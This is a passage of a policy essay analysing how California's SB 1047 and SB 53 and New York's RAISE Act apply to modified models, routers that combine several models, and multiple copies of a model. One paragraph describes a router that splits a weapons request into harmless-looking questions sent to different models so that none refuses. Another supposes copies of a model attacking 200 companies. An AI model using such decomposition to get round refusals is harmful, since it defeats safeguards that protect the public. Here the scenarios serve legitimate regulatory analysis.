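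Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developer. In March 2025 they found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", though they noted that it is hard to prove a modification caused the harm. They want governments to watch for such cases before regulating modifiers. The filtering experiment supports their emphasis on the original developer, because only that developer can install the most durable safeguard so far.

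If duties on modifiers become necessary, they suggest a combined test that would apply only to people who modify a model the law already regulates. A modifier would have duties if it knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or if it had other reasons to believe its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Those reasons might include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute. They suggest initially setting the compute threshold very high, for example at 10 percent of the threshold for original models. The modifier would have to register and show that it had either not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or dealt with the danger.

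If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the compute figure would be 10^25 FLOP. B's fine-tune used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below that figure, so B would have no duties unless it knew it had weakened the safeguards or had some other reason for concern. Company F's 4 × 10^25 FLOP is above the figure and would count as a sign of possible risk. Someone who deliberately removed A's refusals would be covered, however little they spent.

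The test would still miss Cursor, because Kimi K2.5 is too small for the law to regulate. This is so even though Cursor's estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training is far above the figure. The test would probably also miss C, which trains a new model on A's answers instead of modifying A's model. Both exclusions follow because Williams and colleagues deliberately chose to reinforce the rules on frontier models without extending them to other models.

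They also draw on European food safety law, which requires businesses to be able to identify their suppliers and business customers. A similar rule could require companies to record which model they started from and how they changed it, so that a regulator could trace an incident back to its source. SB 53 does not require even a frontier developer to name the base model in its transparency report. The public learned which model Composer 2 was built on because users noticed the name Kimi.

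## Systems assembled from several models and tools

Unlike Cursor, which trained the model it sells, Companies D and E don't change any weights. D writes a program around A's model, and E combines models from three developers. Their products may still do things that none of the models inside them can do alone. None of the four texts has a term for such a product, so whether a law covers one depends on what "model" means in that law.

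The AI researcher Jeremy Howard recommended in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (17 June 2024) that legislators regulate AI systems instead of models. Two days later, he explained in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* how the bill had confused the two.

### A definition borrowed from another bill

At the time, SB 1047 defined an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. The Assembly's privacy committee told Howard that the wording came from AB 2885, a separate bill meant to give "artificial intelligence" one meaning across several California laws. The committee also sent him the American and foreign definitions that the wording combined. Howard found that all of them described systems rather than models.

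A's weights do nothing until a program runs them. The system includes that program and its tools, data and controls. Howard concluded that a definition written for systems did not work for models, and that the bill therefore covered none of the large models it was meant to regulate.

That conclusion is too strong. SB 1047 also referred to training, fine-tuning and weights, which are features of models, and a court would be very unlikely to choose an interpretation under which the bill applied to nothing. But Howard was right about the words. They describe D's finished product at least as well as they describe A's weights, so a product assembled from several models might itself be a "model".

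The drafters changed the definition before the bill passed, though it is unclear whether Howard's articles prompted them. In the final text, which AGORA reproduces, the borrowed words define "artificial intelligence", and "model" has no definition of its own. Later drafters did not follow this approach:

| Text | Meaning of "artificial intelligence model" |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | An engineered or machine-based system |
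| SB 1047, as passed | No definition |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | An information system, or a component of one |
| SB 53 | An engineered or machine-based system |
| RAISE Act, 2026 text | An engineered or machine-based system |

California thus returned in 2025 to the wording Howard had criticised, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies that wording.

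### Can a product be a model?

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a kind of foundation model, and a foundation model as a kind of artificial intelligence model. If "artificial intelligence model" includes products, the two narrower terms might too.

An Attorney General who wanted to bring E's product into scope would start with the plain words, since the product runs on machines, receives a request and infers what to return. In the findings that open SB 53, the Legislature also said it wanted to alert the public to harms from the "very most advanced artificial intelligence systems". If E's product is a model, the computing that trained its three parts arguably also trained the product, so the three amounts would be added together.

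New York's 2025 wording supports this argument better than California's. The New York text defines a model as an information system "or component" of one, so a complete system can evidently be a model.

One argument against treating E's product as a frontier model is that the definitions require training. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, and a frontier model must be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. E did no training. It combined parts that had already been trained, and the combined product was never trained as a whole.

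The counting rule in SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text also fits a single model better than a combined system. It counts the computing power used in the original training run of "a preceding foundation model" and in later changes to that model, but it has no step for adding up models that companies trained separately. This is not conclusive, because the rule lists what the total "shall include" without excluding anything else, and courts often read a singular noun to cover more than one thing.

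The other clauses are stronger evidence. SB 53 defines deployment as making a frontier model available for, among other things, "combination with other software". That wording would be odd if the combination were itself the frontier model. SB 1047 is clearer, because one of its exclusions refers to "other software, including other models". A second model in a product is therefore software that accompanies the covered model, and E's product counts as a combination even though its other parts are also models.

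E has a further defence under SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text, which treat a company as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. E used none, so it would have no duties even if its product were a frontier model. The meaning of "system" therefore matters most when one company has trained all the parts itself.

### Five products under four texts

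The following products show how the texts differ. Company A's model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs $200 million at a dollar per 10^18 operations. Company E's product is now a router, a program that sends each request to one of three frontier models, each from a different company. Company J has trained five models with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, or 2 × 10^26 in total, and sells them as one product. A and J each have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

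| Product | SB 1047, as passed | RAISE Act, 2025 text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2026 text | Who owes duties | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sells its model with tools | Model and product | Model | Model | Model | A | Harm that A's model helps to cause, including through the product |
| D sells A's model with tools | Model and product | Model | Model | Model | A, not D | The same |
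| E sells a router over three frontier models | Each model, and the product | Each model | Each model | Each model | The three developers, not E | Harm that a particular developer's model helps to cause |
| J sells its five smaller models as one product | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nobody | Probably none |
| Many copies of A's model work together | Model and every copy | Model | Model | Model | A | Harm that the copies help to cause |

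All these results depend on the further tests of causation and severity in each text.

**A's model with tools.** A is responsible under every text, but SB 53 leaves some doubt about whether adding tools requires a new transparency report. The duty applies to a "substantially modified version" of a model, and A has not changed the weights. But a model that can run code and search the web may be much more dangerous than one that only answers questions, so a large developer's published standard for substantial changes should cover tools as well as further training.

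The texts also define deployment differently. New York's 2025 text counted A's own use of its model as deployment, while SB 53 and the 2026 text count only making the model available to a third party. If A runs a service that returns finished translations, and customers never instruct the model directly, A could argue that it is using the model itself and has not deployed it. The argument is weaker if the product lets customers instruct the model. Either way, a large developer must assess the catastrophic risks of using its models internally.

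**A's model in D's product.** D has no developer duties under any of the texts because it has trained nothing. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed several exemptions from SB 1047, including an express one for application developers, because the list created "various loopholes". The committee worried that OpenAI might buy a computing cluster, train its next model there and claim not to be a developer. D still fell outside the bill because the committee's new definition of a developer covered only those who had done the initial training or a large enough fine-tune. New York's loosely worded registration penalty almost certainly does not cover D either.

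If someone asks E's product for a plan to make a weapon, its router splits the request into harmless-looking questions and sends each to a different model. All three models would have refused the whole request. Nobody is responsible for the router, although each of the three developers is responsible for its own model.

Under SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text, a catastrophe counts only if it arises from an incident involving "a frontier model doing" one of several listed things, such as providing expert-level assistance with a weapon. Each developer could say that its model gave only ordinary help, and might also rely on the exclusion for information that is publicly accessible in similar form, because each answer may be in a textbook even if the complete plan is not. If one of the models combined the answers, its developer would have the weakest defence. If ordinary software combined them, all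 three developers could have a reasonable argument, and E would still have no duties.

The duty to report incidents has the same weakness. The developers must report an incident once they discover it, or in New York once they know enough to reasonably believe it happened, but each sees only the questions that reached its own model. E can see the whole conversation but has no duty to report, and may do so only as a member of the public. New York's amendment also does not stop a large developer from arguing that another person or factor was responsible, so each of the three could blame the others or E.

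None of J's five models reaches 10^26 FLOP, so J's product has no covered component. J has spent $200 million on training, but New York's 2025 text counted only spending "in training frontier models" towards the $100 million total for a large developer, and J had spent nothing on those.

Treating the whole product as a model would not have brought J under New York's 2025 text either. That text also required a frontier model of this size to have a compute cost above $100 million, measured by the "final training run". J had five final runs at $40 million each, so none exceeded the threshold on its own. This cost test was the clearest obstacle to covering J in any of the texts, even though the 2025 text had the broadest definition of a model.

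SB 53 and the 2026 text have no cost test, so J has the most to lose if a court treats the product as one model. In that case J would meet the definition of a frontier developer, because it trained all the parts and used all the computing. On the better reading, J is still not covered, because its product did not go through a training process of its own. New York's definition of a "person" does not change this, since it could make five companies that act together one developer but does not combine their models.

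One technical reason not to add the totals is that the research behind compute thresholds relates performance to the computing used to train a single model. Five models trained on similar data will mostly learn the same things, so J's product may be much less capable than one model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. But it may be much better than any of its parts, especially if J lets them work for a long time and check each other's answers, and the training total does not measure that improvement.

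The answer could change if J joined the five sets of weights into one network and trained it further. Large models often have parts that work on different inputs. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, is one model but uses only a small share of its weights for each token. J could argue that the counting rule includes only one "preceding foundation model", so its total is 4 × 10^25 FLOP plus the extra training. But the state would have a better argument than before, because the product would be a single trained model and all 2 × 10^26 operations would have gone into its weights.

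**Copies working together.** Running a model does not count as training it, so a thousand copies of A's model have the same training total as one. Those copies are in scope because A's model is, while a thousand copies of one of J's models would be out of scope, however much computing power it took to run them.

SB 1047 dealt with copies most directly, by treating every unmodified copy as a covered model derivative. New York's 2025 text required A to describe how it tested whether its model could be "executed with increased computational resources" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Running a thousand copies at once fits that description well. SB 53 and the 2026 text have no such requirement, although a careful risk assessment would cover that possibility.

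The later texts may also make it harder to add up damage from separate attacks, because the casualties or damage must pass the threshold in a "single incident". If copies of A's model attacked 200 companies and did $10 million of damage to each, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but A could say there were 200 incidents. The Attorney General could answer that copies following a common plan caused a single incident. SB 1047 avoided much of this dispute for attacks on critical infrastructure by covering a "series of cyberattacks".

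### The clauses on combination with other software

SB 1047's drafters anticipated that customers would build products from frontier models. The bill's fourth kind of derivative, a copy of a model "combined with other software", covered D's product regardless of what it cost to build. The bill required A to consider such combinations in its tests and to take reasonable care that its safeguards would work for them. A had to be able to shut down D's product only if A controlled the copy inside it.

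New York's 2025 text had no provision on derivatives, but it required a large developer's safety protocol to describe how the developer evaluated whether its model could "be combined with other software" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A could not satisfy this by testing its model only in a plain chat window. The duty applied no matter who built the combined product, so A had to consider what D or E might do with its model.

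The 2026 amendment removed that requirement. A large frontier developer's framework must now cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, outside evaluators and internal use, but combination with other software is not one of them. The amended law refers to such combination only in the definition of deployment and in an exclusion from catastrophic risk, as in SB 53.

Under the definition of deployment, A deploys its model when it offers it to D as a component, so A must publish a transparency report. A's risk assessment includes risks from deployment, so a large developer should consider foreseeable products like D's. But A can decide how to do so, whereas New York's earlier text required it to describe a test.

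Each of these clauses extends the responsibility of the developer of a covered model or a frontier model to what others build with it. None applies to a product because of what its parts can do together, so the clauses do not apply when every part is below the threshold, as in J's product.

The law may cover only the least important part of a product. Suppose E uses A's frontier model only to sort incoming requests, while J's five models do the difficult work. A has duties for its model, but J still has none. If the product causes a disaster, A will probably be able to show that sorting requests did not contribute materially to it.

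### Material contribution

Three of the texts exclude some harms caused by a model combined with other software. SB 1047 excluded the harm if the covered model had not added materially to what the other software could do. SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text exclude it if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm itself.

Suppose A's model chooses which company to attack, and a separate hacking program then carries out the attack as it would against any other target. Under SB 1047, A could argue that its model did not improve the hacking program's ability. Under the later wording, choosing the victim looks more like a contribution to the harm. If A's model had written the hacking program, it would probably have made a material contribution under either test.

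None of the texts defines "materially". The word requires more than A's model being present in E's product, but it does not seem to require that the model be the main cause, so three models in the product could each contribute materially to the same attack. A court would probably ask what the model did, how important that was and perhaps whether other software could easily have done it.

The exclusion may have less effect in SB 53 than it appears to, because the main definition of catastrophic risk already requires a material contribution. The main definition concerns whether the developer's activities, such as releasing the model, will contribute to the harm, while the exclusion concerns the model's own contribution. It is hard to think of a case in which A's release contributed materially to an attack through D's product but A's model did not. The exclusion mostly serves to reassure A that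 it is not responsible for everything a product does just because the product contains A's model.

New York's 2025 text had no exclusion for combinations. The general test was whether the developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Three extra conditions, including that the developer's activities be a "substantial factor", applied to harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". If a person used E's product to attack a hospital, those conditions would help A. If the product acted on its own, they would arguably not apply, and A would have to rely on the general test.

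### What the drafters wrote

The June 2024 committee analysis quotes federal guidance that AI risks can emerge from a system's "interactions with other AI systems", but it does not discuss systems assembled from several models and tools. It explains the amendments on computing thresholds, shutdown and the definition of a developer in detail, but does not explain the amended text's clause on combination with other software.

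Lawmakers probably did not choose the word "system" to cover products like E's. In the same document, Senator Wiener's statement describes the bill as setting guardrails for "the largest, most powerful AI systems", and the committee's summary refers to developers of "especially advanced AI systems". The bill was about individual models above a training threshold, so Wiener and the committee seem to have used "model" and "system" as synonyms.

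By September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was aware of AI agents, programs that use models to pursue goals over many steps. Its analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), quotes a description of agents "delegating tasks to other agents" with little or no human oversight. The analysis's discussion of who must comply covers training compute, revenue and future changes to the definitions, but not agents that run on several different models.

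The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations came closest to raising the problem in a letter printed in that analysis. They complained that SB 53 did not fully recognise third parties who "modify and/or build on top of a foundation model". They wanted lawmakers to limit the original developer's responsibility for such changes and to clarify everyone's role, but they did not ask for a rule covering products made from smaller models.

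The two analyses, including the statements by Wiener printed in them, do not address a product whose parts are all below the threshold. A legislator could have raised the point in a hearing or floor debate, but these documents contain no evidence that lawmakers considered a product like J's and decided to leave it out.

### Regulating systems or companies

Howard proposed changing "artificial intelligence model" to "artificial intelligence system" and "covered model" to "covered system". He argued that nobody can reasonably guarantee a model's safety before someone builds it into a system, because the same weights can serve many purposes. A law on systems would therefore put the duty on the people who decide how to use the model.

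A developer cannot test in advance every product that will use its model, but the final text of SB 1047 required reasonable care, not a guarantee. A developer can connect its model to common tools and test the result, as OpenAI did when it gave gpt-oss-120b a web browser. Such tests can reveal serious dangers before release.

Howard also acknowledged a serious drawback. A law on systems would prevent only accidental harm by well-meaning users. It would not stop a malicious person from downloading a model and causing harm on purpose. He thought legislators had to choose between tighter control, which would keep large models inside a few companies, and wider access, which would give more people, both well-meaning and malicious, full use of them.

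Renaming the terms would also leave the threshold unclear. If the bill still required a system to be "trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, lawmakers would have to say whether to add up the computing used to train its parts. If they did, D and E would have duties because of computing that other companies had used. This would break Wiener's promise that companies building applications would have no new duties.

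Lawmakers could avoid these questions by regulating companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should target large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Under such a law, a regulator would not have to decide whether a product is a model. The law could require a covered company to manage the risks of everything it builds, including products that combine small models.

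The result for J would depend on how the law defined large developers. New York's 2025 definition was partly based on the company, because it used the company's total spending on frontier models. If it had counted spending on all model training, J's $200 million would have been twice the limit. J would still not have been a large developer, because the definition also required a company to have trained at least one frontier model.

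A test based on company size would do little to cover E if E spent nothing on training and had few customers, even if its router combined the three most capable models in the world. The trade associations cited the California working group's warning about size tests when they told lawmakers that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size".

SB 53 considers a company's size only after the company has trained a frontier model. J has the revenue of a large frontier developer but none of the duties. A law of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend could cover J directly because of its size or activities.

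### The case for a narrow scope

A rule based on individual models is easier to follow. A can calculate its training total before it starts, and D knows that it has no duties because it has trained nothing. E would find it much harder to calculate a total for its router, because developers often keep their training compute secret and E may replace one of the models at any time. If the law counted only the models that answered a request, the total could change from one customer to the next.

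When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether a company can tell before training or deployment that it is covered, how complicated the question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The Legislature listed "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" for review, but not "artificial intelligence model", the term with the borrowed definition.

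A narrow rule also keeps the costs on companies that can pay them. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can track the few companies that do very large training runs and roughly predict what those runs will produce, which keeps the burden on big developers and away from users. If the computing used to train a model also counted toward every product that called it, a small firm's customer service chatbot that used one frontier model would exceed 10^26 FLOP.

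But Caputo also warns that developers may be moving away from improving models mainly by using more computing in the first stage of training, the approach that made these predictions possible. As more of a product's abilities come from tools, longer reasoning or cooperation between models, a regulator can learn less from the amount of computing used to train any one part. That weakens the case for looking only at models, though it does not make E's total easier to calculate.

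Lawmakers could cover J without covering D or E by adding up the computing used to train only those models that one company has trained and sells as a single product. J knows how much computing it used, and no application builder would have to count computing used by another company. But J could avoid the rule by selling the five models separately and letting customers connect them with a free program. The rule would also cover some harmless products, such as a phone assistant that combines large models for speech, images and translation. Lawmakers would also need a test of what the combined product can do, which J could not carry out until it had put the parts together.
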